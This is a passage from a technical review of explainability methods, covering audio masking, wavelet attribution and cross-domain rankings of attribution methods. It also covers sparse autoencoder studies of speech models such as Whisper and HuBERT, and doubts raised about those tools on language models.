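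A second network produces the mask. Let X be the spectrogram, M the mask and y the classifier's original answer. Training looks for masks that make this total as small as possible:

loss on (M × X, y) − loss on ((1 − M) × X, y) + a penalty for large masks

The loss is low when the classifier still gives the answer y, so the network learns to keep sound that supports y and to leave as little support for y as possible in the part it removes.

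L-MAC beat the other methods on most faithfulness tests. On mixtures of two sounds, playing only the selected part to the classifier raised its confidence in 61% of cases, compared with 14% for Grad-CAM. But these tests measure much the same thing the network learned to do, a problem that also affects AHA, the trained explainer for images. L-MAC also passed two tests that measure something different. Retrained classifiers lost accuracy faster when the researchers removed the sounds L-MAC had selected than when they removed random ones, and L-MAC's masks changed when they randomised the classifier's weights.

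The recordings contained environmental sounds, such as animals and machines, with speech only as background noise. Listeners can easily tell apart two environmental sounds in a mixture. An audible explanation of speaker identification might be much harder to interpret, because the evidence that identifies a speaker is part of the same voice as everything else in the recording.

Paissan and colleagues also asked 15 people to rate how well each explanation matched the part of the recording that belonged to the predicted class, taking sound quality into account. L-MAC averaged 64 out of 100 on new recordings, compared with 51 for an earlier method. A version of L-MAC trained to sound more like the original recording averaged 67, but with so few listeners, the three-point difference could be due to chance. That version raised the classifier's confidence in only 46% of cases, compared with 61%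 for L-MAC, so the version listeners rated higher did worse on this faithfulness test.

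## Comparisons of one method across several kinds of input

Most of the evidence on images, text and speech comes from separate teams using separate tests, so it can't show whether a ranking of methods on one kind of input holds for another. Finding out requires one team to run the same methods on several kinds of input. If the best method on photographs were also the best on sound or text, researchers in those fields could adopt the ranking along with the software.

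A rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree. With n methods, and d as the difference between a method's positions in the two rankings, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

A rank correlation is 1 for identical orders, −1 for opposite orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The correlations below are calculated from the studies' published scores.

### Wavelets on sounds, photographs and scans

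In *One Wave To Explain Them All*, Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues (2025) argue against scoring pixels, because a pixel's score shows where the evidence is but not what it is. They instead score wavelet coefficients, which describe how a signal changes at each place and scale.

The simplest wavelet works with averages and differences. Take four sound samples with the values 5, 3, 8 and 8. Their average is 6. The first pair averages 4 and the second 8, so the pairs lie 2 below and 2 above the overall average. The samples in the first pair lie 1 above and 1 below that pair's average, and the samples in the second pair are equal. Apart from a scaling factor, the four numbers 6, −2, 1 and 0 contain everything in the original signal.

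Suppose a model's output is the first sample minus the second. The ordinary gradients for those two samples are 1 and −1. Among the wavelet numbers, only the third has a nonzero gradient, and it represents a rapid change at the start of the recording. The Wavelet Attribution Method (WAM) computes these wavelet gradients for sound, images and three-dimensional scans. It has a noise version based on SmoothGrad and a path version based on Integrated Gradients. Kasmi and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot be applied to text.

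One comparison tested WAM against four older methods on 400 recordings of everyday sounds, 1,000 ImageNet photographs and 298 scans of adrenal glands. The figures are insertion minus deletion, so higher is better. The brackets give the order of the older methods.

| Method | Sounds | Photographs | Scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.264 (1st) | 0.000 (4th) | −0.077 (4th) |
| SmoothGrad | 0.184 (2nd) | 0.010 (2nd) | −0.051 (2nd) |
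| Grad-CAM | 0.072 (3rd) | 0.061 (1st) | −0.055 (3rd) |
| Saliency (plain gradient) | 0.066 (4th) | 0.008 (3rd) | 0.009 (1st) |
| WAM, path version | 0.176 | 0.370 | 0.098 |
| WAM, noise version | 0.197 | 0.350 | 0.070 |

The 0.264 looks like a slip, since the separate insertion and deletion scores give 0.267 − 0.047 = 0.220, but the order is the same with either value.

The ranks of the four older methods differ by 3, 0, 2 and 1 places between sounds and photographs. The squared differences add up to 14, so Spearman's rank correlation is ρ = 1 − (6 × 14)/(4 × 15) = −0.4. The same calculation gives −0.8 between sounds and scans and 0.2 between photographs and scans.

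With only four methods, 9 of the 24 possible orders would give a correlation of −0.4 or lower by chance. Still, the difference between sounds and photographs held up when Kasmi and colleagues used other data and networks. The four methods came in the same order on a second collection of sounds as on the first. On three other image networks, the correlation with the order for sounds was between −0.6 and −0.8, while correlations among the image networks were between 0.4 and 1.0.

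That would be decent evidence that the kind of input matters, if the result didn't depend so heavily on the score. Here are the correlations again, with deletion and insertion taken separately:

| Pair | Insertion minus deletion | Deletion only | Insertion only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sounds and photographs | −0.4 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Sounds and scans | −0.8 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| Photographs and scans | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

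The deletion test ranks the four methods in the same order on sounds and photographs, but the insertion test reverses that order on photographs. Switching tests on one network therefore changed the ranking more than switching from sounds to photographs did under deletion.

WAM also outperformed traditional methods less consistently than the paper's summary claims. It did much better than they did on photographs, but worse than Integrated Gradients on the first set of sounds. On the second set, both versions of WAM scored about −0.08, below all four older methods. The test may also treat WAM differently, because the features it removes for WAM are wavelet coefficients. Setting these to zero removes edges or texture at one scale, which damages a photograph differently from blacking out pixels.

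### Earlier comparisons

At least three earlier papers had evaluated attribution methods across several kinds of input, although Kasmi and colleagues write that, to the best of their knowledge, nobody had. Gan, Ji and colleagues (2022) tested their method on images and text in *Is your explanation stable?*, and Li, Du and colleagues (2023) published a benchmark for the same two in *M4*. Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) covered images, scans and point clouds (sets of points that trace a shape in space) in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, and Kasmi and colleagues used that benchmark's software for their own scans. Kasmi and colleagues may well be the first to compare sounds, photographs and scans.

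Gan and colleagues propose MeTFA, a wrapper around other attribution methods. It makes several noisy copies of the input, explains each one and tests whether a feature's median score is above a threshold. If a pixel's median score were exactly at the threshold, the pixel would have an even chance of scoring above it in each copy. With ten copies, the chance of this happening at least nine times would be 11/1,024, or about 1%, and the chance of it happening at least eight times would be 56/1,024, or 5.5%. Under the usual 5% limit, a pixel therefore has to score above the threshold in at least nine of the ten copies to count as important.

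A second version averages only the middle scores, which makes explanations steadier. It cut the spread in scores roughly in half on both images and text. For RISE, which hides random parts of a picture, the average spread fell from 0.116 to 0.050 with the best choice of noise. For LEMNA, a text method, the spread fell from 0.180 to 0.089 on toxic online comments.

On photographs, smoothing lowered faithfulness, measured as insertion minus deletion, from 0.466 to 0.433 for Score-CAM (a relative of Grad-CAM) and from 0.401 to 0.374 for RISE, but raised it from 0.236 to 0.277 for IGOS. On the comments, it improved LEMNA's results on all three faithfulness tests. Smoothing may help more on text, but Gan and colleagues didn't test any method on both text and images. They also used different kinds of noise, making small changes to pixel values in the images and replacing about half the words in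 the text with synonyms.

### Six methods on images, text and tables

*DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) compares a larger set of shared methods. It ranks every method by ten faithfulness tests on 12 tasks: six with images, four with text and two with tables.

DeepFaith is a network trained to produce explanations. The researchers first explain each input with many existing methods, then drop near-duplicates and any explanation that does badly on the ten tests. The network learns to imitate those that remain. Later in training, it also learns to give each group of features a total score that matches the effect of removing the group. DeepFaith came first or tied for first on all 12 tasks, but this result is less impressive because the researchers used the same ten tests to select its training examples and to judge it. AHA and L-MAC have the same problem.

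The ranking of the older methods is more informative, since the researchers had no stake in it. Six of these methods appear in all three domains. DeepLIFT compares the activity inside a network with its activity on a baseline input, and occlusion is Zeiler and Fergus's method of sliding a patch of filler over the input. The table shows each method's average rank over the tasks in each domain, so lower is better. The numbers for images are higher partly because the image comparison included 15 methods, while the text and table comparisons included nine.

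| Method | Images | Text | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 6.50 (1st) | 4.93 (2nd) | 4.00 (4th) |
| DeepLIFT | 7.33 (2nd) | 6.58 (6th) | 3.35 (1st) |
| Kernel SHAP | 8.17 (3rd) | 5.20 (3rd) | 6.40 (6th) |
| Occlusion | 8.80 (4th) | 3.45 (1st) | 4.60 (5th) |
| LIME | 9.35 (5th) | 5.90 (5th) | 3.70 (2nd) |
| Saliency | 11.57 (6th) | 5.40 (4th) | 3.85 (3rd) |

Between images and text, the methods' ranks differ by 1, 4, 0, 3, 0 and 2 places. The squares of these differences add up to 30, so Spearman's ρ = 1 − (6 × 30)/(6 × 35) = 0.14. For images and tables, the sum is 38 and ρ is −0.09. For text and tables, the sum is 64 and ρ is −0.83.

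The last figure is weak evidence about tables in general. The rankings from the two table tasks have a correlation of about −0.4 with each other, even though both tasks used the same kind of network.

Images and text have more tasks, enough to compare the rankings within each domain and between the two. The average correlation is 0.42 over the 15 pairs of image tasks, 0.39 over the six pairs of text tasks, and −0.09 over the 24 pairs that match an image task with a text task. The rankings show modest agreement within a domain, similar to the 0.35 that Nishankar and colleagues found between image models, but no agreement between the two domains.

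This is the strongest sign in any of these studies that a ranking depends on the kind of input. However, Guo and colleagues used different method settings for images and text, which may also have affected the ranking.

### What changes along with the input

Occlusion ranked fourth of six methods on images and first on text, but it hid a larger share of the input at each step on images. There it used a 50-pixel square window, which covers about 5% of a picture 224 pixels wide. On text it removed one token at a time, or 0.5% of a 200-token review. Occlusion may suit text better, or the window may have been too coarse for the images. The results in the table are consistent with both explanations.

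LIME and Kernel SHAP each had only ten samples, a hundredth of the 1,000 that Gan and colleagues gave LIME. If an image has 196 patches, LIME has to estimate 196 weights from ten observations. Ten samples are closer to enough for a table with a few columns, and LIME rose to second place on tables. But Kernel SHAP came last there, so the number of samples doesn't fully explain the results.

Guo and colleagues tested both occlusion and feature ablation on text. By their description, both methods remove one feature at a time, so they should give similar explanations. On news articles classified by a transformer, however, occlusion tied for the best average rank of the nine methods (2.7), and feature ablation had the worst (8.5). One possible reason is that occlusion removed a token's whole vector, while feature ablation removed single numbers inside it. Whatever the reason, a difference in implementation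 moved nominally the same procedure from the top of the ranking to the bottom within a single domain.

These studies also change the network along with the type of input. Kasmi and colleagues used a convolutional network for the sounds, an EfficientNet for the photographs and a transformer for the scans. Guo and colleagues used three well-known classifiers for images, but an older recurrent network and a basic transformer for text. Nishankar and colleagues found that the correlation between two image networks can be as low as 0.17, so changing the network alone could produce most of the differences above.

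The task also changes with the type of input. Recognising a crow's call, naming one of 1,000 kinds of object and classifying the shape of a gland differ in how many answers are possible and how widely the evidence is spread. A method that favours compact evidence may do well on the crow's call and badly on the gland for reasons unrelated to the call being sound.

Baselines are hard to match across different kinds of input. Both studies used a baseline of zero for Integrated Gradients, but zero is silence in a recording, a flat colour in a photograph and no word at all in a text. Using the same value for all three therefore does not make the comparison fair.

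Finally, three of the comparisons come from researchers presenting a method of their own, which gives them more reason to tune that method carefully than to spend time on the others. Klein and colleagues were not promoting a method. In their benchmark, Expected Gradients, a version of Integrated Gradients that averages over many baselines, performed best overall. Guo and colleagues took two image datasets and three image architectures from that benchmark, but found that Expected Gradients ranked only sixth of the 14 older methods when averaged over the six image tasks.

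### Whether the method failed or the test did

An explanation may score low because it doesn't match what the model used, or because it is right but the test wrongly gave it a low score. Researchers who mistake the second case for the first may conclude that a method doesn't work on sound when the problem is the test.

A random explanation scores zero on insertion minus deletion when both tests use the same filler. Removing pixels in random order produces the same kinds of half-empty image as restoring them in random order, so the two averages match. By that standard, Integrated Gradients did no better than chance on any of the four image networks that Kasmi and colleagues tested, scoring from 0.000 to 0.003. Yet in *Learn to Rank*, the 2026 comparison of methods on ImageNet, Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues measured 0.369 for Integrated Gradients on the vision transformer ViT-B/16.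 The two studies used different networks and fillers, but a method that found nothing relevant in photographs would be very unlikely to score that high, so the near-zero scores are probably due in good part to the test set-up.

Another warning sign is that every method fails in the same way. On scans of blood vessels with one three-dimensional network, Kasmi and colleagues report scores between −0.63 and −0.75, far worse than random, for all six older methods and all four variants of WAM. Gradients, Grad-CAM and wavelets work differently enough that they are unlikely to have all ranked the evidence in nearly reverse order. The cause is more likely to be something about that network, the zero filler or the calculation.

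Li and colleagues included random heatmaps as a control, which makes their results easier to interpret. Their benchmark uses nine image networks on 5,000 photographs and several language models, including versions of BERT, on film reviews. The table shows some of the results for the image network ResNet-50. "Output drop" is the average fall in the output as the highest-scoring parts are removed. "Gap" compares removing the least important parts first with removing the most important first. For "planted patch", they trained a network on photographs with added patches that changed the label, then checked whether the heatmap highlighted the patches.

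| Heatmap | Output drop (high is good) | Gap (high is good) | Infidelity (low is good) | Planted patch (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pixels | 0.599 | 0.008 | 3.015 | 0.078 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.628 | 0.424 | 2.496 | 1.000 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.709 | 0.377 | 2.373 | 0.999 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.701 | 0.369 | 2.323 | 0.998 |

Grad-CAM has the largest gap and finds the planted patch every time, but it barely beats random pixels on output drop. Removing random pixels already ruins most photographs for the network, so even a good explanation can score only slightly better on this measure. The planted-patch test can't rank the three methods because the patch is so conspicuous that they all score almost 1.

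Each of the three methods ranks first on at least one of these measures. Li and colleagues also compared the measures with one another across many networks and methods. The output drop and infidelity, which checks whether the scores predict the effect of random changes, are both meant to measure faithfulness, but the correlation between them was −0.06.

Klein and colleagues applied 20 tests to 17 explanation methods, producing 378,000 scores, and found that the tests disagreed to a similar extent on images, scans and point clouds. On images, the tests agreed more closely than random rankings would in only about 27% of cases for occlusion, DeepLIFT and two other methods. Agreement was much better for some methods, including Kernel SHAP and Expected Gradients.

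They also describe three measures of heatmap simplicity that stopped working when the input grew. The measures treat every pixel separately and give better scores to heatmaps that pick out only a few pixels. Researchers introduced them on very small pictures, such as handwritten digits. On larger inputs, the measures rate Grad-CAM's one smooth patch as more complex than a scatter of dots, although a person would find the patch simpler. Moving a method from images to a long recording could cause the same problem, because the test is carried over with the method.

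Models for which the correct explanation is known let researchers check a test before using it to judge a method. *AttributionLab* did this for images, using models with weights set by hand. *XAI-Units* (2025) extends the approach to a collection of small "unit tests", each with a model built to behave in a known way. If a method fails on such a model, the method is at fault. If it passes but then scores badly on a trained network, researchers have reason to examine the test first.

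### Agreement between methods is not accuracy

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues ran six attribution methods on tables, news articles and photographs. They measured how far the methods agreed with one another, without testing faithfulness. One measure is the share of top features that two explanations have in common. A stricter one also requires each feature to hold the same position. If one method ranks three words as "dull", "plot", "slow" and another as "plot", "dull", "slow", they agree fully on the first measure but on only one word in three on the second.

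The methods often disagreed, so at least some of their explanations must be misleading if each is read as the only set of reasons for the model's output. But agreement wouldn't prove them right, since two methods with the same baseline can be wrong in the same way.

Chance agreement is also higher on small inputs, as it was for short spoken commands. Two random choices of five columns from a table of seven share about 71% of their columns on average, compared with 12.5% for two random choices of five words from 40. Higher agreement on tables could therefore be due to chance, because they have few columns. On photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP scored whole regions while the gradient methods scored pixels, so the two groups were not ranking the same things.

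### One sentence as text, speech and a picture

To isolate the effect of the kind of input, an experiment would have to change little else, which existing datasets don't allow. For instance, MNIST and AudioMNIST contain the same ten digits, but no stroke of a handwritten 7 corresponds to the "v" in a spoken "seven".

Written language does have matching parts. Researchers could take several thousand one-sentence film reviews and present each as typed text, as a recording and as a picture of the printed words. A person reading aloud might reveal the verdict by tone of voice, so a speech generator with flat intonation would be safer. The rest of the design follows from the problems above:

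1. Train the same transformer design on each form, five times from different random starting points, and keep only sentences that all 15 copies classify correctly.
2. Score whole words in every form: the word's tokens, its stretch of the recording or its rectangle in the picture.
3. Hide random words during training, with the same filler that the explanation methods and tests will use, so that no model meets its first gap during a test.
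4. Plant a known clue in some sentences, such as a made-up name that appears only in positive reviews, and check that each test rewards an explanation for finding it.
5. Give every method the same number of samples in all three forms.

Scoring whole words matters most for speech, where Shen and colleagues found poor agreement with smaller pieces.

The analysis would compare the average correlation between method rankings in two groups of model pairs. With five copies per form, 30 pairs share a form of input and 75 don't. If the average were 0.8 within a form and 0.3 between forms, the form of the input would clearly matter. If the averages were 0.8 and 0.75, it would hardly matter, and the earlier differences would have to come from networks, settings or tests. If the average within a form were as low as 0.35, rankings would be too unstable to apply even from one copy of a model to another.

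Researchers could then undo the controls one at a time. Scoring single pixels and 10-millisecond slices instead of words would show how much the size of the scored unit contributes. Replacing the trained filler with black, silence and a zero vector would show how much the baseline contributes. Both steps require only new explanations of the 15 existing models.

A single model that accepts text, sound and images could replace the three separate networks, and most of its weights would be the same for all three forms. Its first layers would still process each form differently, and it might convert the recording and the picture into something close to text before producing its output. The rankings could then agree because the model had removed the difference the experiment was meant to study.

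The design covers only evidence that can be expressed in words. The texture of fur and the pitch of a voice have no equivalent in text, so a ranking that held across all three forms might still fail on photographs of animals or on speaker identification.

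## Studies of the internal features of image, language and speech models

Some researchers study a model's activations, the numbers its layers pass to one another, because a heatmap does not show how the model uses its input. They look for features, which are patterns of activation that respond to one recognisable thing, and circuits, which are groups of features and the weighted connections between them.

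### From image circuits to sparse autoencoders

Chris Olah and colleagues described circuits in an image network in *Zoom In* (2020). One circuit combines earlier features that respond to windows, car bodies and wheels into a car detector. The weights favour windows near the top of the area the detector covers and wheels near the bottom. Readers can check this fairly easily by looking at the pictures that activate each feature and at the spatial layout of the weights between features.

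Some units are harder to explain than others because they respond to several unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call these units polysemantic. The usual explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network represents more features than it has units, so it spreads each feature across many units that also help represent many other features.

Language models have the same problem, and researchers who study them made the sparse autoencoder (SAE) the standard tool for separating mixed features. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) recounts that researchers used a version of the tool on images in 2013 and on word vectors in 2018, before others applied it to transformer language models. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reported that the learned features scored higher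 for interpretability than the alternatives of the time, and that single units in the model's main stream of activations scored no better than random directions.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Let x be the vector of activations that one layer produces at one position in the input. The SAE converts x into a longer vector z, whose entries are the strengths of the features, and then tries to rebuild x from z:

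z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ |zⱼ|

The function σ sets many values to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction that represents one feature. The first term of the loss penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises the use of many or strong features. λ sets the balance between the two terms. Some versions drop the second term and keep only the k strongest features.

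Suppose x has two numbers and the SAE has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The encoder uses the same directions, there are no biases, and only the strongest feature stays active. For x = (3, 4), the strengths are 3, 4 and 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5. The SAE keeps the third feature and rebuilds x as 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), without error. For x = (3, 1), the strengths are 3, 1 and 2.6, so it keeps the first feature and rebuilds x as (3, 0), with a squared error of 1.

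The first two features could also have rebuilt (3, 4) perfectly, with strengths 3 and 4. If λ is 0.1, that solution has a loss of 0.7, compared with 0.5 for the third feature alone, so training favours the third. But the model might store "laughter" in the first number and "woman's voice" in the second. The third feature would then mean "woman laughing", a combination that the model does not store separately. Both solutions reconstruct (3, 4) perfectly, so the reconstruction cannot show which one matches what the model stores. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) cites an argument that the penalty can favour common combinations over their components.

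These equations are the same for photographs, sentences and recordings, because all three are now lists of vectors. But x represents a patch in many image models, a token in a language model, and about 20 milliseconds of sound in a speech model such as Whisper. The method works better on some representations than on others. Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026) tried it on EnCodec, a network that compresses audio, but left the results out of their paper *AudioSAE* because the features were not sparse enough.

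### Looking, reading and listening

Training produces thousands of features identified only by number. Researchers usually name a feature by collecting the inputs that activate it most strongly and looking for what they share. This last step differs most between image, language and speech models.

A person can see within seconds what a page of image patches has in common. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* lets a user select patches in a photograph and find similar patches in other photographs.

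For text, either a person or a language model reads snippets. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini up to 15 snippets per feature and prompted it for a short description. A second copy of the model used the description to predict which of 100 new snippets activated the feature, as half of them did. The feature's interpretability score is the accuracy of these predictions, and guessing would give an expected score of 0.5.

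For audio, a person has to play the clips one after another, and a 20-millisecond clip is too short to recognise. Aparin and colleagues therefore used several methods in AudioSAE. They listened to clips, averaged the spectrograms around the active moments, and searched for features that matched existing labels such as "laughter". To name features automatically, they also joined each feature's active moments into two-second chunks, used a captioning model to describe the chunks, and used GPT-4o-mini to summarise the descriptions. This produced names such as "ringing alarms" and "birds chirping", but it described a feature for the sound "ba" as "a man is speaking", because the captioning model had learned mainly from music and other non-speech sounds. *AR&D* (2026) also names the features of an audio language model by summarising captions of representative clips, so its names depend on the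 captions too.

Some audio studies evaluate features without naming them. *Towards Interpretable Framework for Neural Audio Codecs via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trains one classifier to recognise accents from a codec's original vectors and another from the SAE features. The smaller the drop in score from the first classifier to the second, the more interpretable the paper rates the codec. This comparison shows how much accent information the features retain, but not whether a person can understand them.

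### The 2025 study of speech recognisers

In *Beyond Transcription*, Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025) studied the internals of speech recognisers without using SAEs. They examined Whisper-large-v3, which has a 32-layer audio encoder and a 32-layer text decoder, and Qwen2-Audio, which connects the same encoder to a language model.

The researchers first trained small classifiers, called probes, on the recogniser's activations. The best probe identified the speaker's gender in 94.6% of 500 test recordings, while Qwen2-Audio was right 87.8% of the time when asked directly. Another probe distinguished four English accents with 97.0% accuracy. A probe can show that the activations contain this information, but not that the recogniser uses it.

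Probes on Whisper's decoder could also separate its perfect transcripts from its worst ones, with 93.4% accuracy on one collection and 88.1% on another. For Qwen2-Audio, the figures were 70.2% and 83.6%. Most everyday transcripts fall between these extremes and would be harder to sort. The paper reports groups of 150 and 200 recordings but a total of 400, so the size of the test is uncertain.

Glazer and colleagues looked for causes with patching, a technique that replaces some of a model's activations to see how its output changes. They generated 700 spoken sentences in which one word was unexpected, such as "white lice" where a listener would expect "white rice". Whisper transcribed the expected word instead of the spoken one in 153 of them. Replacing some of its activations with ones recorded from white noise corrected 136 of the 153. Changes to the encoder alone corrected 130, which suggests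 that the encoder handles meaning as well as sound. But changes to the decoder corrected 126, including many of the same sentences. A sentence therefore seems to have counted as corrected if any of many replacements worked, which makes a high total easier to reach.

The most specific result concerns Whisper, which sometimes repeats a phrase over and over. On 102 recordings that tended to cause this, changing one of the decoder's 640 attention heads, which reads from the encoder, stopped 78.1% of the repetitions. The same recordings seem to have been used both to find the head and to measure its effect, so the figure may be lower on new ones.

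Glazer and colleagues also passed the output of earlier encoder layers straight to the decoder to see what text it would produce. Qwen2-Audio produced the sentence "Kids are talking by the door" for 390 of 400 recordings, whatever the language. They suspect that the model memorised it from a collection of emotional speech. However, the decoder normally receives only the last layer's output, so this test, like those with blacked-out photographs, gives the model unfamiliar input.

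### AudioSAE on Whisper and HuBERT

Aparin and colleagues trained SAEs on every encoder layer of Whisper-small and HuBERT-base, a speech model that learned from recordings without transcripts. They used about 2,800 hours of speech, music and other sounds. Each SAE expands 768 activations into 6,144 features, of which about 50 are active at a time.

They tested stability by training a second SAE from a different random start. Two features counted as the same if they were active on mostly the same data. The paper's summary gives the stable share as over 50%, but for HuBERT this holds only in later layers:

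| HuBERT layer | Features with a match in the second SAE | Share of 6,144 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 419 | 7% |
| 4 | 1,768 | 29% |
| 7 | 2,930 | 48% |
| 10 | 4,295 | 70% |
| 12 | 3,164 | 51% |

At most 180 features matched between HuBERT and Whisper in any of these layers. The researchers suggest that the models learned different features because their training differed.

Some features had clear meanings. One in HuBERT's fourth layer responded to whispered speech, with an F1 score of 0.6 out of 1, and others marked the beginning and end of speech. No single feature reliably detected breathing or animal sounds. The researchers labelled features with phonemes and reported accuracies of 0.92 for Whisper and 0.89 for HuBERT, but they counted a moment as correct if any active feature had the right label. With about 50 active features and only about 40 phonemes in English, some matches could be due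 to chance.

To test whether the features separate one sound from another, the researchers removed those most useful for recognising the spoken letter "A". Removing 1,152 features, about 19%, almost erased the letter, while the other vowels remained recognisable until more than 27% were gone, which suggests that the vowels are partly separate. In language models, by contrast, removing tens of features can erase a concept such as gender or occupation. The researchers attribute the difference to redundancy in speech, which also weakened the attribution methods that mask small pieces of a recording.

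*From Black Box to Biomarker* (2025) applied sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to a model that detects Parkinson's disease from the voice. The model's predictions depended largely on how fast the spectrum changed and how noise-like it was in quiet parts of the recording. A doctor would want to know whether those quiet parts reflect the patient's voice or the recording conditions, because detectors of synthetic voices have relied on silence.

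### Whisper's invented transcriptions

Whisper sometimes outputs fluent sentences when a recording contains only noise. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) used the SAEs from AudioSAE to try to predict and prevent these hallucinations.

To predict the problem, they trained simple classifiers on either the raw activations or the SAE features. A classifier's score is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen problem recording above a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. Averaged over layers, classifiers trained on raw activations scored 0.76 on Whisper small and 0.77 on Whisper large-v3, while those trained on SAE features scored 0.74 and 0.80, so the SAE made little difference to prediction.

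Changing the strengths of 10 features in large-v3 while it ran, which the researchers call steering, made a large difference to prevention. They compared steering with adding one fixed vector to the raw activations, and tested both on 26,963 recordings without a speech task. They checked ordinary transcription separately.

| Whisper large-v3 | Non-speech accepted as speech | English word errors | Chinese character errors |
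|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 86.9% | 2.1% | 9.3% |
| Raw activations, last layer | 82.4% | 4.1% | 5.6% |
| SAE features, last layer | 29.0% | 2.4% | 42.9% |
| SAE features, two layers | 27.3% | 3.7% | 59.9% |

The English figures come from clear audiobook recordings. The damage to Chinese is severe, and part of it comes from the SAE rather than the steering. On Whisper small, replacing the activations with the SAE's reconstruction was enough to raise the Chinese error rate from 22.0% to 30.4%, averaged over layers. The researchers think this is probably because the SAE had not been trained on Chinese speech.

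Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, describe how to avoid this kind of damage by adding back whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. In the earlier example, the SAE rebuilt (3, 1) as (3, 0). Lowering the first feature from 3 to 2 in that reconstruction would give (2, 0), which also loses the second number. Adding back the error gives (2, 1), so only the intended change remains. Steering could still harm the model's Chinese, but the harm would come from the intended change and not from the reconstruction error.

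The 86.9% also depends on how recordings were counted. A recording counted if Whisper's own scores would let its text through as speech, and the rule did not require anyone to read the text. AudioSAE used a different rule based on one of those scores. On FSD50K, a collection of everyday sounds, Whisper small's rate was 26% under the AudioSAE rule and about 82% under the later one. The reductions within each study are informative, but neither rate measures how often Whisper invents a sentence.

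### Doubts raised on language models

Doubts about SAEs come mostly from language research, where researchers have had more time to test them. O'Neill and colleagues cite work showing that SAEs trained on the same language model from different random starts learn substantially different features. SAEs also miss some of what a model knows. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but an SAE with 34 million features had features for only about 60% of them.

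Results on practical tasks are mixed. Lamsiyah and colleagues reviewed 138 studies and found that the apparent advantage of SAE features often depends on what they are compared with. In one classification study, SAE features looked less useful once the researchers added stronger classifiers that used the raw activations. In a test of steering a model towards a chosen language, a method using raw activations scored 84.5, against 42.3 for one using SAE features. The result on Whisper was the opposite. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the SAE, because the language test used different layers for the two methods and the Whisper study chose its raw vector and its SAE features by different procedures.

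A more basic concern is that a high interpretability score may not reflect anything the model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models with random weights. In many settings, the features scored about as well as those from trained models. This test applies the idea behind weight randomisation for heatmaps to features. A random network still receives real text, so a feature can respond consistently to a certain word even if the network has learned nothing about it.

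In *SAEBench* (2025), sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on a trained model did clearly better than SAEs on a random one at most tests that use known labels, but only slightly better on automated interpretability. The small difference in interpretability may therefore be due more to the score than to the features. Some of the gain on the labelled tests still reflects the better model, since probes on the raw activations were 94% accurate for the trained model and 84% for the random one.

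Korznikov and colleagues randomised part of the sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead of the language model. They kept that part fixed, trained the rest, and compared the result with a fully trained SAE. The best partly random SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained SAE, and 0.73 for editing facts in the model, compared with 0.72. Among 73,728 features, some will match almost any concept by chance.

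But the version that did best at editing was not very random, because its feature directions could turn up to about 37 degrees from their random starting points. With the directions fixed completely, the editing score fell to about 0.56. With the encoder fixed instead, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7 for interpretability. So learning does improve scores on some tests, and the headline comparison uses the best baseline for each test.

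The results on their artificial data are harder to explain away, because the true features are known. The researchers mixed 3,200 features into vectors of 100 numbers, with about 20 active at a time. In the more realistic version, where some features were much rarer than others, four kinds of SAE accounted for about 71% of the variation. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, nearly all of them common, and the fourth recovered 43%.

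Attribution methods also do not reliably identify which features matter. Xie and Al-Moubayed scored the SAE features of the language model GPT-2 Small with several attribution methods, then changed each feature to measure its effect. The methods' rankings correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, but with the size of the measured effects at no more than 0.28.

### Whether anyone has repeated the checks

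Researchers have partly repeated some of these checks on image models. Korznikov and colleagues compared trained and untrained SAEs on CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, by looking at the photographs that activated each feature. Some trained features were clearer in two of the four layers, but many in the other two were ambiguous. The researchers gave no scores and chose rare features.

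*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compares SAEs trained on CLIP with an untrained SAE and with random activations. Scores that match features to concepts people had labelled in the photographs dropped sharply in both random conditions. Another score, which compares each item's neighbours in two representations, was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones. Some measures used on image models therefore also fail to favour trained SAEs over untrained ones, but at least two pass this check. Random activations are a cruder control than a random network because they contain no information about the photograph.

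No study of a speech model appears to have compared SAEs on trained and random networks. AudioSAE compares its best features with randomly chosen ones, which shows that the ranking of features is informative but not that the speech model's training produced them. A random network would probably still pass on loudness and pitch, so features for silence, a steady hum or the start of speech might appear without any training. The AudioSAE code is public, so someone could run it on an untrained HuBERT and see which features remain.

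### Images do not lead every kind of explanation

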